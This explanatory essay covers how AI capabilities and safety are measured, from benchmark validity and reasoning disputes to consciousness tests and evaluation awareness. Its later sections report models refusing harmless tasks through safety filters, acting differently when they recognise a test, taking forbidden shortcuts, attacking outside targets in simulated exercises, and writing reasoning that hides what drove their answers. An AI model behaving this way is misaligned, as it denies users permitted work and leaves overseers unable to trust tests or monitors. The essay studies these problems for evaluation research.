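Boring's 1923 definition of intelligence as what the tests test would make that judgement unnecessary. If "reasoning" means the ability to do well on a reasoning test, any model with a high score can reason. Boring meant the definition as a starting point, so that psychologists could begin measuring before they agreed on a theory. But if every test defines its own ability, two reasoning tests that rank the same models in opposite orders don't contradict each other, and nobody can discover that a test is bad.

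In *Construct Validity in Psychological Tests* (1955), Lee Cronbach and Paul Meehl proposed a better approach for qualities, or constructs, that no single observation can define. The tester states how the construct should relate to other things and then checks whether the scores show those relationships. If a test measures reasoning, for example, people who do well on it should also do well on other reasoning tests and learn logic faster, but they needn't be better at recognising faces. When such a prediction fails, the test may not measure the construct, the theory may be wrong, or the experiment may have been faulty. This method requires a theory, but the theory can be about behaviour alone, as in the reasoning example.

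People who build AI benchmarks often skip this work. Bean, Kearns and colleagues (2025), in *Measuring what Matters*, had 29 experts review 445 benchmarks from leading conferences between 2018 and 2024. Of the articles reviewed, 78.2% defined what they were measuring, though nearly half of those definitions were contested. Only 53.4% offered evidence that the benchmark measured what it was meant to measure, and 16.0% used statistical tests or estimates of uncertainty to compare results. Many benchmarks also reuse whatever questions are available. For instance, a school mathematics exam that forbids calculators uses numbers that keep the arithmetic easy, so a model's score on it is a poor guide to how the model handles larger numbers.

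Desai, Truong and colleagues (2026), in *What AI Benchmarks Actually Measure*, ran the kind of checks Cronbach and Meehl had in mind. They compared how 56 benchmarks ranked 53 models. Tests of the same ability should rank the models similarly, and tests of different abilities should agree less.

One prediction of this kind came true. Developers train models to refuse dangerous requests, and researchers built "over-refusal" tests to catch models that also refuse harmless ones. Models that did well on refusal tests tended to do badly on over-refusal tests, as the designers expected. But tests of reasoning agreed with tests of knowledge about as well as with other tests of reasoning. Desai and colleagues also found that benchmarks marked by a language model resembled one another more than benchmarks that supposedly measured the same thing did.

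Their clearest example of a mislabelled test is BBQ, which is supposed to measure social bias. One question says that Maria and John often go to the gym together and asks which of them is strong. The right answer is that there isn't enough information to tell. A prejudiced model might answer "John", but so might a model that reasons badly. The ranking of models by BBQ accuracy was closer to their rankings on reasoning tests than to their rankings on other bias tests. BBQ accuracy is often the only measure of bias that companies report when they release a model, so a buyer may mistake better reasoning for less prejudice.

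### Passing without the ability and failing with it

In *Machine Psychology*, Hagendorff, Dasgupta and colleagues (2024) recommend that researchers ask whether the behaviour in any test reliably implies the construct, and whether the absence of the behaviour implies that the construct is absent.

Besides memorising answers, a model may succeed without the ability by using a clue in the questions. Experimenters guard against this with a control, a version of the test that removes the suspected clue and changes as little else as possible.

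Claims that a model thinks like a person need extra care. Researchers trained Centaur, a language model, on more than ten million choices people made in psychological experiments, and it predicts such choices well. In *Taming the Centaur(s) with LAPITHS*, Da Pelo, Donvito and colleagues (2026) argue that inferring from such a match that the model works as people do is an "ascription fallacy". On one standard task, they nearly matched Centaur's fit to human choices using other language models that had no training on the task and only received information about its structure. Centaur's developers trained it to predict human choices, so we can learn little about its mechanism from its success.

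A high score for correct answers also does not show that a model answers as people do. In *COGGYM*, Wu, Wang and colleagues (2026) tested 50 models on 258 experiments on common-sense judgement. On the text experiments, the best model's average answers accounted for 59% of the variation in people's average answers, whereas the average answers of one half of the human participants accounted for 93% of the variation in those of the other half. The models had improved much faster on mathematics and coding tests than on this measure.

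Failure can mislead too, which is why psychologists separate performance from competence. In *Performance vs. competence in human–machine comparisons* (2020), the psychologist Chaz Firestone applied this distinction to image recognition. Engineers had made patterns that look meaningless to people but that neural networks confidently label as familiar objects. Such a network has to choose from a fixed list of labels, so it can't answer that a pattern only looks a little like an armadillo. Its mistakes therefore may not show that it sees nothing as we do, although they had seemed to prove it. When Firestone and a colleague asked people to guess which label a machine had given such a pattern, the participants did much better than chance.

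A language model may fail a test even if it has the ability being tested. The test may also require something else, such as using an awkward answer format. It may allow the model too little text to work out the answer. Or another process inside the model may interfere with the one that would have produced the right answer. Millière and Rathkopf use the term "auxiliary oversight" for ignoring such obstacles.

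Removing an obstacle can reveal an ability, but whoever removes it may also do part of the task for the model. In an experiment in *Assessing mentalization in humans and large language models* (Sohail, Zhong and colleagues, 2026), a model played an employee who chose in each round whether to work or shirk, and a computer program played an employer who chose whether to inspect. GPT-4.1 averaged 18.5 points a round with ordinary instructions. When the researchers had it predict the employer's choice and used the best reply to that prediction as its move, it averaged 27.8, about as many as people earned.

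That looks like an ability the ordinary instructions had hidden, and GPT-4.1 did predict the employer better than chance. But the same change raised Gemini 2.0 Flash's score from 14.2 points to 22.4, even though its predictions were worse than chance. Its improvement can't have come from a hidden ability to predict the employer.

Blaming a model's failure on an obstacle can become the kind of excuse Skinner complained about. The explanation is credible only if the model succeeds once someone removes the obstacle, and if removing it doesn't also supply the answer. Two recent disputes about reasoning depended on whether these conditions were met.

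### School mathematics with an extra sentence

GSM8K is a benchmark of about 8,500 school mathematics problems that need only basic arithmetic. Developers have used it so widely that many models have probably been trained on its questions. To avoid this problem, Mirzadeh, Alizadeh and colleagues (*GSM-Symbolic*, 2024) turned 100 of the problems into templates and generated 50 versions of each with new names and numbers. They tested 25 models, and most did worse on the new versions than on the originals.

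A further test added a sentence to maths problems that sounds relevant but doesn't affect the answer. In one problem, Oliver picks 44 kiwis on Friday and 58 on Saturday. On Sunday he picks twice as many as on Friday, "but five of them were a bit smaller than average". The correct total is 44 + 58 + 88 = 190, but two of the models, including OpenAI's o1-mini, subtracted the five small kiwis and answered 185. One small model's accuracy fell by more than 65%, and even the accuracy of o1-preview, then among the strongest models, fell significantly.

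Mirzadeh and colleagues concluded that current models were incapable of genuine logical reasoning and instead imitated solutions from their training data. Later researchers have treated the two parts of their evidence differently.

The evidence for the drop on new names and numbers is now weaker. Długosz, Oliveira and Díaz-Rodríguez (2026), in *The Importance of Being Statistically Earnest*, repeated that test on 20 of the models. They treated the 50 versions of each problem as related rather than independent, since a model that does poorly on the original will probably do poorly on all its versions. Only 8 of the 20 models then showed a statistically significant change.

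Długosz and colleagues also found that the new versions contained larger numbers than the originals, although Mirzadeh and colleagues had tried to keep them similar. They measured the load of a problem by adding up the base-10 logarithms of its numbers:

γ = Σ log₁₀(n)

The kiwi problem uses the numbers 44 and 58, and adding their base-10 logarithms gives an arithmetic load of 1.64 + 1.76 = 3.4. Changing the numbers to 440 and 580 would raise the load to 5.4 without making the reasoning any harder. Allowing for this load removed the significant effect in half of the remaining cases, so in those cases a weakness in arithmetic had been mistaken for a weakness in logic.

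This reanalysis did not cover the irrelevant sentences, which might lower accuracy simply by making problems longer. *A Four-Stage Decomposition of Word-Problem Solving and Mechanistic Fragility* (2026) tests this with neutral filler sentences. Filler without digits made no measurable difference to accuracy, filler containing a number lowered it by 5 to 7 percentage points, and sentences of the kind Mirzadeh and colleagues used lowered it by roughly 10. So the added length doesn't explain the drop. The models tend to use a number because it is there, and more so when it seems to belong to the story.

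A pupil might do the same, since nearly every number in a school problem is there to be used. If the models were only following that convention, a few examples should have corrected the error. Mirzadeh and colleagues showed models eight solved problems that each contained an irrelevant sentence. One small model did no better and another did slightly worse. For those two models, at least, the convention does not fully explain the failure.

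Newer models vary widely in how well they handle irrelevant information. *The Logic Chain Breaking Point* (2026) reports testing open-weight models, whose weights anyone can download, on four-step logic problems with irrelevant rules mixed in. Most were still reliable with 32 extra rules. Two small models, Phi-4-reasoning-plus and Qwen3.5-9B, made no mistakes even with 128, while a 14-billion-parameter version of DeepSeek-R1 fell to 65% accuracy with 64 extra rules. However, *Lost in the Noise* (2026), which tested reasoning models and agents on cluttered inputs, calls them "highly fragile".

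The leading models of late 2026 rarely make this kind of mistake, but they haven't stopped altogether. In *Humanity's First Exam*, Kelly, Kementsietsidis and colleagues (2026) gave 18 recent models tasks that people find easy. In 8% of the wrong answers, the model had either solved a familiar version of the question, such as a well-known riddle, and missed the detail that the testers had changed, or accepted a false premise. These errors made up under 1% of all answers. The models avoid them so often that an occasional failure to ignore irrelevant or familiar material is a more plausible explanation than a general inability to reason.

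### The Illusion of Thinking

In June 2025 Parshin Shojaee and colleagues at Apple, several of whom had worked on *GSM-Symbolic*, published *The Illusion of Thinking*. They tested models that write out long reasoning before answering, including Claude 3.7 Sonnet and DeepSeek-R1. They used four puzzles whose difficulty they could raise step by step, and checked every move with a simulator.

One puzzle was the Tower of Hanoi, in which a player moves a stack of discs from one peg to another, one disc at a time, without putting a larger disc on a smaller one. The shortest solution for n discs takes 2ⁿ − 1 moves. The models did well with a few discs, but their accuracy collapsed to zero as the number grew. Near the collapse they also wrote less reasoning, although they had room for more. Giving them the solution method in the prompt made little difference. Shojaee and colleagues took these results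 as evidence of a basic limit on the models' reasoning.

Alex Lawsen replied within days in *The Illusion of the Illusion of Thinking* (2025), with three objections:

- The models had to print every move. Some of them stated that they knew the pattern and were stopping because the list was too long, and the simulator marked this as a failure.
- Some of the puzzles had no solution. In the river-crossing puzzle, pairs of people have to cross in a small boat under rules about who may be left with whom. With six or more pairs and only three seats, nobody can do it, but models still lost marks for failing.
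- When Lawsen asked for a short program that would print the solution for 15 discs, which takes 32,767 moves, the models wrote one correctly.

The objection about unsolvable puzzles is decisive for the cases it covers, but the objection about length is only partly right. If each move takes about ten pieces of text, a ten-disc solution needs about 10,000, well within the 64,000 that Claude was allowed. Solutions would not exceed that limit until 13 discs, and Claude's performance collapsed with fewer discs than that.

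But an early collapse doesn't require a limit on reasoning either. A model that knows the method perfectly and makes an occasional slip will almost never finish a long list without one:

| Discs | Moves | Chance of a perfect list if each move is 99% reliable | If each move is 99.9% reliable |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5 | 31 | 73% | 97% |
| 7 | 127 | 28% | 88% |
| 8 | 255 | 8% | 77% |
| 10 | 1,023 | 0.003% | 36% |

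At 99% accuracy per move, the model seems to master the puzzle with five discs and fail completely by ten, although its method has not changed. A person copying out a thousand moves by hand would probably make a mistake too. Lawsen avoided this problem by asking for a program instead, but that tests something slightly different, because a model could reproduce one of the many textbook programs for the Tower of Hanoi from memory.

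Iñaki Dellibarda Varela and colleagues tried to separate these explanations in *Rethinking the Illusion of Thinking* (2025). They let models solve the Tower of Hanoi in stages, so that no single answer had to be very long, but the models still began to fail at around eight discs. When given only river-crossing puzzles that have a solution, the models solved some with more than 100 pairs. The original study had therefore overstated one failure and misdescribed another, but it had found a real weakness in carrying out long procedures. These results all come from models of early 2025, and a current model that can run its own programs will print 32,767 correct moves without difficulty.

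Both disputes relied entirely on behavioural evidence, and the experiments still ruled out several explanations that a single score had left open.

### Estimating ability from a pattern of answers

Testers can also get more out of the answers they already have. A plain percentage treats all questions alike, so a model that solves ten easy problems gets the same score as one that solves ten hard ones. Item response theory, which psychologists developed for school and aptitude tests, estimates the difficulty of each question together with the ability of each test-taker. Its usual formula is:

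P = 1 / (1 + e^(−a(θ − b)))

P is the probability of a right answer, θ is the test-taker's ability and b is the question's difficulty on the same scale. The parameter a measures how sharply the question separates strong test-takers from weak ones. When ability equals difficulty, P is 50%.

Suppose that a is 1 for every question, and that a model gets questions of difficulty −1 and 0 right and one of difficulty 2 wrong. We can try out several values of θ and see which makes these results most probable:

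| Ability θ | Right on −1 | Right on 0 | Wrong on 2 | All three |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 73% | 50% | 88% | 32% |
| 1 | 88% | 73% | 73% | 47% |
| 2 | 95% | 88% | 50% | 42% |
| 3 | 98% | 95% | 27% | 25% |

The best estimate of the model's ability, θ, is about 1.2, though with only three questions this is very rough. A model of that ability should solve a problem of difficulty 3 about 14% of the time, and the tester can check this prediction. The formula also shows which patterns of results are unlikely. A model with θ = 1.2 has only about a 1.4% chance of both failing the question of difficulty −1 and solving one of difficulty 3, so a tester who sees this should suspect that the hard problem was in the training data.

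The Epoch Capabilities Index, which the research group Epoch AI launched in 2025, applies much the same formula to whole benchmarks. Each model gets one capability number, and each benchmark gets a difficulty and a slope. Models released years apart are seldom tested on the same benchmarks, because developers drop a benchmark once it becomes too easy. The index can still compare them if enough models released in between were tested on both the old benchmarks and the new ones. Epoch AI set the scale by assigning arbitrary scores to two reference models, so a model that scores 150 isn't one and a half times as capable as one that scores 100.

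None of this requires a view about how a model works. A system that reasons and a system that looks up answers can have the same θ. In MacCorquodale and Meehl's terms, θ is an intervening variable, a summary of results. But the formula still involves some theory, since it assumes that one number is enough to describe a test-taker, that a question that is hard for one test-taker is hard for all of them, and that answers to different questions are independent once we know the test-taker's ability.

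Desai and colleagues tested whether one number can summarise a model's ability. For each pair of benchmarks, they predicted individual answers twice, once using a single ability estimate for each model and once using a separate estimate for each benchmark. Separate estimates hardly improved the predictions for reasoning and knowledge tests, but they helped much more for refusal and over-refusal. This supports using one number to summarise how today's models perform on capability tests.

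Models' scores on reasoning and knowledge tests can rise together even if reasoning and knowledge are separate abilities. Among schoolchildren, shoe size and vocabulary rise together because both increase with age. Similarly, training a bigger model on more text tends to improve both its reasoning and its knowledge. A model trained only on logic could break this pattern, and a single score for both abilities would then be misleading.

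Another approach is to rate what each question demands. For GSM8K, Bean and colleagues suggest rating how much reading comprehension and logical reasoning each problem needs. In *General Scales Unlock AI Evaluation with Explanatory and Predictive Power* (2025), Lexin Zhou and colleagues rated questions on a large scale for 18 demands, including several kinds of reasoning and knowledge and how unusual the question is. Each model then gets a profile of its ability on each demand, which testers can use to predict how it will do on a question no model has tried.

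Such profiles are more informative than one score, but they depend on more theory. Someone has to decide which demands exist, and the ratings assume that a question demands the same things of every system, even one that has stored the answers. Human intuitions about difficulty are also a poor guide to what is hard for models. Kelly and colleagues found that the types of task people found hardest tended to be the easiest for models. People did worst on logical deduction, which the models almost always got right, whereas counting objects in a picture was easy for people and hard for models.

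### One right answer and sixteen

All these methods estimate how often a model succeeds, but someone who gives it a routine job may need it to succeed every time. *Humanity's First Exam* measures the difference. Its 544 tasks include counting mugs in a photograph and following a simple formatting rule. They are grouped into 136 families, each with an original task and three close variants. Kelly and colleagues ran each task six times on each model, without tools.

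From these six runs they estimated the chance that at least one of four attempts is right, and the chance that all four are. If c of the n runs were correct, the chance that k of them chosen at random are all correct is:

[c / n] × [(c − 1) / (n − 1)] × … × [(c − k + 1) / (n − k + 1)]

Suppose a model gets a task right in five runs out of six. Its ordinary score is 83%. Any four of those runs must include at least one right answer, so the model scores 100% if one success in four is enough to pass. But the chance that four runs picked at random from the six are all right is 5/6 × 4/5 × 3/4 × 2/3, or 33%. If the same holds for all four tasks in a family, the chance that all sixteen answers are right is 0.33⁴, or about 1%.

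The results for four of the 18 models show how far apart these measures can be:

| Model | Right on one attempt | At least one right of 16 in a family | All 16 right |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-6.2 Astra | 97.8% | 100% | 92.4% |
| Gemini 4 Carbon | 95.6% | 100% | 80.5% |
| Claude Opus 5.5 | 91.2% | 99.3% | 63.0% |
| Gemini 3.5 Flash-Lite | 68.7% | 98.8% | 18.6% |

Kelly and colleagues treat success in at least one of sixteen attempts as the ceiling of a model's capability. This is reasonable for the strongest models but generous for the weakest. A single success shows competence only if luck is an unlikely explanation, and a system that guessed at random among four answers would succeed at least once in sixteen attempts 99% of the time.

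The column on the right also needs care. If GPT-6.2 Astra's errors had fallen at random, a 97.8% success rate would have produced sixteen right answers in a row only about 70% of the time. The actual figure was 92.4% because the errors were concentrated in a few tasks. Averaged over all the models, about half of the shortfall came from tasks that a model got wrong in all six runs and half from tasks that it sometimes got right. Users can learn to avoid tasks that a model always fails, but unpredictable failures are harder to plan for.

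A model that failed one task in a family was only slightly more likely than usual to fail the others, which counts against the idea that it lacked the ability the family was meant to test. Most of the wrong answers (73%) came from misreading pictures, and many were off by one. Some failures had nothing to do with the task. Claude Opus 5.5's safety filters blocked 1.6% of its attempts at these harmless questions, and without those refusals it would have scored 67.4% instead of 63.0%. Claude Haiku 5.5 sometimes reasoned for so long that it reached its output limit before giving an answer. A tester should set such cases aside when making a claim about competence, but count them in full when making a claim about whether the product works.

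The exam doesn't measure how often models fail at easy tasks in general, because Kelly and colleagues kept only tasks that at least one of the models used for selection had failed. It also doesn't show that people are more consistent. Human volunteers got 90.8% of their answers to the tasks in the final exam right, but they answered each original task only once and weren't asked to do sixteen in a row.

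### Testing for belief by behaviour alone

Researchers can also use behavioural tests to study belief, a term that sounds much more mental than "accuracy". *Beliefs and Behavior in Language Models* treats a belief as a number between 0 and 1 that should predict many different responses. The study used three kinds of case: patients who might have chronic kidney disease, players who might be the hidden villain in the party game Werewolf, and pairs of conditions in social science experiments, where the model had to judge which would produce the higher result. The researchers asked the model 16 questions about each of 500 cases of each kind. Some required a probability and others a decision, such as whether to test the patient.

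If the model acts as though it has a belief, its answers to some of the questions should allow an observer to work out the number, z, and predict the rest. For decisions, the main formula is:

logit P(yes) = α + β · logit(z)

Here logit(p) is the logarithm of p / (1 − p). The formula has the same form as the one in item response theory, with belief in place of ability. β must be positive, so that a stronger belief always makes the matching decision more likely. Without some such restriction the result would be trivial, because a single number with unlimited decimal places can encode any set of answers.

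For the most capable models, the predictions ranked pairs of cases correctly about 80% to 95% of the time, where chance is 50%. Adding a second number did not detectably improve the predictions. The models' own stated probabilities had more than 90% of the predictive value of all the other answers combined, so asking a capable model what it believes, in this sense of "believes", is a fairly good way to find out.

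The researchers also described the same decision in three ways: as a rule to act if the probability was above one third, as a choice in which a missed case was twice as bad as a false alarm, and as a bet that paid two to one. Someone who weighs only expected gains and losses should switch from no to yes at the same probability each time. Weaker models often needed more confidence to say yes when the decision was described as a bet, but this effect was largely absent in the strongest models.

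These results support using belief as a tool for prediction. They also help people who test for deception, since a lie is a statement that the speaker believes to be false. But a model can be consistent without being sincere. Friedman and Duede's distinction between believing a claim and merely accepting it applies here, because a model might adopt an assumption for the sake of the exercise and reason from it in all 16 answers. A model that misreported its view in the same way every time would also be just as predictable as an honest one.

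## Behaviour that changes with training and with being tested

A model may misreport its view every time because its training rewarded it for doing so, or it may answer differently in tests than in ordinary use. In either case, testers could collect thousands of answers and still reach the wrong conclusion, even though collecting more answers usually helps.

### The gaming problem

Training causes the most trouble for tests of consciousness, the capacity to have experiences such as pain. A chatbot may write that it feels lonely when nobody talks to it. People have described loneliness in novels, diaries and forum posts, and a model that learns to continue such text will learn to describe loneliness whether or not it feels any. The philosophers Jonathan Birch and Kristin Andrews call this the gaming problem. Despite the name, the problem arises even if the model has no aims, because it imitates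 text by people who did have the experiences.

Later training can make a model's claims about its own consciousness even less reliable as evidence. *Taking AI Welfare Seriously* (2024) gives the example of a developer that trains a system to keep users engaged. If claims of consciousness hold users' attention better than denials, the training will favour such claims. A developer that finds the claims embarrassing can train the model to deny being conscious. If training would make a model call itself conscious 95% of the time whether it was conscious or not, hearing it say so shouldn't change anyone's estimate of how likely it is to be conscious.

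A system card is a developer's report on a new model's abilities and safety, published when the model is released. According to Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Mythos 5.1, the model's most frequently expressed concern is that its self-reports may be positive only because of its training. The concern is reasonable, but people have often raised it in print, so it isn't evidence that the model has special insight.

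Researchers who study animals have less of this problem. They identify behaviour and anatomy that accompany conscious pain in people rather than reflexes, and look for the same markers in other species. An injured crab that tends its wound can't have learned to do so from descriptions of human pain.

The philosopher Susan Schneider proposed a conversational test for machine consciousness, with increasingly demanding questions about ideas that people base on inner experience. To prevent systems from gaming the test, she would admit only those that have had no access to information about consciousness. *Can LLMs make trade-offs involving stipulated pain and pleasure states?* (2024) warns that this restriction may make such tests unusable for language models. A developer would have to remove every mention of pain, colour, boredom and longing from the training text, which would leave little human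 writing. If a model trained on the remainder still described experiences, that would be much better evidence of consciousness than today's chatbots can give.

Testers also have no confirmed case of a conscious AI system on which to calibrate a test, as *From cacophony to hierarchy* points out. Psychologists, by contrast, can try out a depression questionnaire on people whom doctors have already diagnosed.

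### Indicators from scientific theories

Patrick Butlin, Robert Long and colleagues proposed in 2023 that investigators look at how a system works instead of what it says. They took 14 "indicator properties" from scientific theories of consciousness. According to global workspace theory, for example, the brain runs many specialised processes in parallel, and information becomes conscious when it enters a limited-capacity workspace that broadcasts it to all of them. The investigator therefore checks whether an AI system has such a workspace. Reading about global workspaces can teach a model to talk about them without giving it one.

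The more indicators a system has, the more seriously Butlin, Long and colleagues would take the possibility that it is conscious. They assume that the right computations are enough for consciousness, whatever hardware runs them. Their 2025 follow-up, as Hughes and Nguyen (2026) summarise it in *Triangulating Evidence for Machine Consciousness Claims*, puts more weight on uncertainty and on combining several indicators.

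The theories are in dispute, an objection Palminteri and Wu also make. An investigator who gives global workspace theory a 30% chance of being right, and finds that a system satisfies it completely, can get at most 30% confidence from that theory that the system is conscious. Other theories may add to the total, but nobody knows whether 30% was a sensible figure. All these theories describe humans and animals, and a conscious machine might work quite differently.

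Vorobeva, Tomkins-Flanagan and Kelly, in *Behavioral Evidence is Still Insufficient to Identify Consciousness*, reply that behavioural tests have the same limitation, because their designers also took the signs they look for from humans and animals. Such tests also miss conscious beings that don't act like healthy ones. A patient with locked-in syndrome may be fully aware but unable to move, and only measurements of the patient's internal state can reasonably establish this. The reply is fair, but showing that behavioural tests are no better does not support the theories.

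Vorobeva and colleagues also argue that Bayesian inference can't turn insufficient evidence into sufficient evidence. A series of good performances in Turing's viva could add up to sufficient evidence even if no single one is enough, unless the gaming problem makes the behaviour equally likely with or without consciousness.

Hughes and Nguyen want to combine behaviour, internal indicators, tests that disturb the system, and checks on how easily human observers are impressed. In February 2026 they tried the behavioural part on OpenAI's GPT-5.2 Pro. They asked it three questions about its nature, each in five wordings, and it averaged 0.89 out of 1 for specific, coherent answers that acknowledged uncertainty. Its answers were stable across the wordings, and its score hardly changed when they told it to play a fully conscious being. But it failed all four tests in which they put stronger pressure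 on its answers by changing the conditions, for instance by framing a question to encourage or discourage claims about itself. GPT-5.2 Pro also marked its own answers, which Hughes and Nguyen acknowledge as a weakness. They declined to give a probability that it was conscious because they had not collected the human ratings their method requires.

### Public opinion

Shevlin (2025), in *Behaviourism's Revenge*, argues that chatbots now imitate human conversation so well that their behaviour alone will lead many users to believe they have minds. He cites a survey of 300 Americans in which about two-thirds thought it at least possible that ChatGPT has experiences. In another survey, covering more than seventy countries, over a third of respondents said that an AI system had seemed to understand their emotions or to be conscious. The second figure is hard to interpret because it combines two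 responses, and feeling understood by a machine is much weaker than believing it is conscious.

Shevlin also imagines that we meet friendly aliens, work with them and in some cases fall in love with them, then discover years later that our best theories classify their brains as unconscious. We might well abandon the theories rather than our friends. He thinks AI companions may put similar pressure on scientists to treat consciousness as partly a status that society negotiates.

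Shevlin's prediction about public opinion is plausible, but public opinion is weak evidence about machines. *AI and Consciousness* (2026) describes research on eight features of a chatbot that lead people to see it as conscious, including fluency, empathy and unexpectedness. Developers can strengthen or weaken several of these features in training, so a company could make people more likely to see its chatbot as conscious just by adjusting its tone.

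### How often models recognise a test

Many testers only want to know whether a model behaves safely, not whether it is conscious. But the model may behave differently when it recognises a test. This recognition is called evaluation awareness. *Disentangling Verbalized Evaluation Awareness and Refusal through Neuron-Level Intervention* (2026) distinguishes between recognising a test, saying so, and acting on it. Published rates of evaluation awareness often measure only one of the three.

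The simplest way to check whether a model can recognise a test is to show it a transcript and ask. In 2025 Joe Needham and colleagues did this with nine leading models and 1,000 transcripts from 61 sources. They measured the probability that a model would rate a randomly chosen test transcript as more test-like than a randomly chosen transcript from real use. Guessing would give 0.5. The best result was 0.83 overall and 0.95 for transcripts in which an AI agent used tools.

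Li, Ochwang'i and colleagues (2026), in *EvalDetectBench*, repeated the exercise with 12 models and 746 newer transcripts and got results from 0.76 to 0.89. Within each company's range, the newest model did best. They also found that all the models judged text written by Claude to be more like real use than text by GPT or Gemini models, so the mix of writers in the real transcripts can change which model scores highest.

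A model that can recognise a test when asked may never consider unprompted whether it is being tested. Testers therefore also count how often a model raises the possibility in its written reasoning. Li and colleagues report that the testing organisation Apollo Research saw this in up to a third of one group of runs with Claude 3.7 Sonnet in 2025. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) gives more recent figures. Some come from Apollo's tests for deception and sabotage, and others from coding tasks that OpenAI's staff had given to earlier models and the company replayed with new ones.

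| Model | Situation | Reasoning mentioned a test |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.5 | Apollo's tests, very high reasoning effort | 27.7% |
| GPT-6 Astra | Apollo's tests, very high reasoning effort | 41.1% |
| GPT-6 Astra | Apollo's tests, maximum effort | 50.6% |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | Replayed coding tasks | 2.8% |
| GPT-6 Astra | Replayed coding tasks | 9.6% |
| Several earlier models | The original coding tasks | 0.76% |

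These are minimum rates, because a model can recognise a test without mentioning it. Anthropic therefore also uses tools that read a model's internal activity. For Claude Mythos 5.2, released in November 2026, these readings linked awareness of a test to a concrete choice in 43% of audit transcripts, compared with 32% to 36% for three earlier models. But Anthropic hardly estimates how this awareness changed those choices, as cheema complains in *Anthropic should measure the effect of evaluation awareness* (2026).

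Chow (2026), in *Like US models, Chinese AI is learning to 'game' safety tests*, reports that evaluation awareness in Chinese models also rose within a few months, from almost none to nearly the level of American models.

### Whether recognition changes conduct

A model's recognition of a test is a problem only if it changes the model's behaviour, and some experiments have found large changes. According to *Eval Awareness is Becoming a Problem*, a talk published by the research organisation FAR.AI, Anthropic suppressed internal features of Claude Sonnet 4.5 that were associated with fake or suspicious content, and the model then mentioned testing less and misbehaved more.

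Other results are weaker or show the opposite. *A Model Organism for Studying Unverbalized Evaluation Awareness* (2026) cites one experiment in which adding or removing remarks about testing in a model's reasoning changed how often the model took covert actions. It also cites another in which such changes had at most small effects on the answers of open-weight models.

*Eval-production behavior gaps in agent safety and the role of eval-awareness* (Hsu and Arnesen, 2026) compared how six models handled warnings and restrictions in tests and in similar situations in real use. All six did worse in the tests. Telling a model that it was in a test made no significant difference, but telling it what the test measured moved its results substantially, in one direction if the information was correct and in the other if it was wrong. For example, an agent that treats a test as a measure of whether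 it finishes the job may ignore a warning that the testers wanted it to respect.

*Fable 5.2 is a Step Change in Situational Awareness* (peralice, 2026) reports that Claude Fable 5.2 took a forbidden shortcut in 34% of runs of one task, but in only 7% when the prompt began with a sentence saying that the task belonged to a benchmark of agent behaviour. Fable 5.1 took the shortcut in 57% of runs without the sentence and 53% with it. The sentence mentions both that the task is a test and what the test measures. peralice spent a couple of days on the work and calls it very tentative.

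Models can also misbehave because they think nothing is at stake. In simulated cybersecurity exercises, the UK AI Security Institute found that GPT-6 Astra attacked outside targets in 60 of 499 runs when the instructions didn't specify whether the internet was off limits, and in 2 of 500 when they ruled it out more explicitly. Its reasoning often mentioned that the environment might be simulated, which it was. If the model attacked only because it suspected a simulation, the test overstated the danger. But the Institute notes that in earlier security incidents, models from other companies wrongly described parts of a real environment as simulated before going out of bounds.

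### One per cent in tests, five per cent in use

Tests can measure a low failure rate precisely and still badly underestimate failures in ordinary use. Suppose, with invented figures, that a model correctly classifies 80% of tests as tests and never classifies real use as a test. If it fails in 5% of the cases it classifies as real use and in none of those it classifies as tests, it will fail in 1% of tests but 5% of real use.

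| | Share of cases it takes for real use | Failure rate in those cases | Overall failure rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Tests | 20% | 5% | 1% |
| Real use | 100% | 5% | 5% |

If the developer runs 10,000 tests, about 100 will fail, and the usual calculation gives a failure rate between 0.8% and 1.2%, far below the true rate in use.

A random sample of only 200 conversations from real use would usually reveal the difference. If the failure rate in use were also 1%, the sample would contain six or more failures less than 2% of the time. At the true rate of 5%, it would do so about 94% of the time. The developer could therefore decide in advance to investigate if six or more failures turn up.

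Reviewing conversations for failures works only if reviewers recognise them and they aren't too rare. If one conversation in 10,000 ended in serious harm, the developer would need to review about 30,000 to have a 95% chance of seeing at least one such case.

Hsu and Arnesen's results show that a model can also behave worse in tests than in use. If the rate were 5% in tests and 1% in use, a developer might hold back a model that was safer than it looked. The same kind of sample would reveal this, but it would have to be somewhat larger to be as dependable.

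### Whether written reasoning can be trusted

Much of this evidence comes from models' written reasoning, so it matters whether that reasoning is faithful, meaning that it reflects the process behind the answer. Claude's explanation of how it added 36 and 59 was unfaithful, because it described the textbook method but Claude's activations showed a different one.

In 2025 Yanda Chen and colleagues at Anthropic added hints to multiple-choice questions to test whether models' reasoning was faithful, meaning that it disclosed what influenced their answers. If a model switched to the hinted answer, the hint had probably influenced it, so they checked whether its reasoning mentioned the hint. Claude 3.7 Sonnet mentioned it about 25% of the time and DeepSeek-R1 about 39%. Someone reading only the reasoning would usually have missed why the answer changed. *Chain-of-Thought Faithfulness of Reasoning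 Models* (2026) found that faithfulness in 15 newer models varies with where a cue appears and how explicit it is.

Written reasoning counts as behaviour even if users never see it, because it is output, and training can shape it like any other output. Unlike an ordinary explanation, it can help to produce the answer, because the model's earlier reasoning is part of its input. Experimenters can check whether a step affects the answer by editing that step and seeing whether the answer changes. The result of a long calculation may depend on nearly every line, while a remark such as "this may be a test" may have no effect.

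The written reasoning of leading models has also become less informative. OpenAI found that GPT-6 Astra was less likely than GPT-5.6 Sol to reveal its misbehaviour in its reasoning and could more easily control what it wrote there. It could also do many more tasks without writing any reasoning. OpenAI found no sign that it hid one line of thought inside text about something else. If a model remarks on being tested less often, it may therefore be recognising fewer tests, or it may only be writing less down.

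### Better tests and data from real use

Testers can respond by making their tests harder to distinguish from real use. OpenAI's *Predicting LLM Safety Before Release by Simulating Deployment* describes taking real conversations with identifying details removed, keeping the earlier part fixed, and having the new model write what comes next. For GPT-6 Astra, OpenAI did this with 54,218 coding tasks from its own staff, using a second model to simulate the tools. When a judge model compared replayed tasks with the originals, it picked the replay as the real one 42.6% of the time, not far from the 50% expected from guessing.

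The replay produced 34 serious misbehaviour flags for Astra and 73 for GPT-5.6 Sol. Excluding the tasks in which either model mentioned a test made little difference to this comparison, which is some evidence that test awareness does not explain Astra's improvement. But the monitor that raised the flags relied on the models' written reasoning, and Astra's reasoning reveals less. OpenAI also cautions that its staff's coding tasks differ from how the public uses the model.

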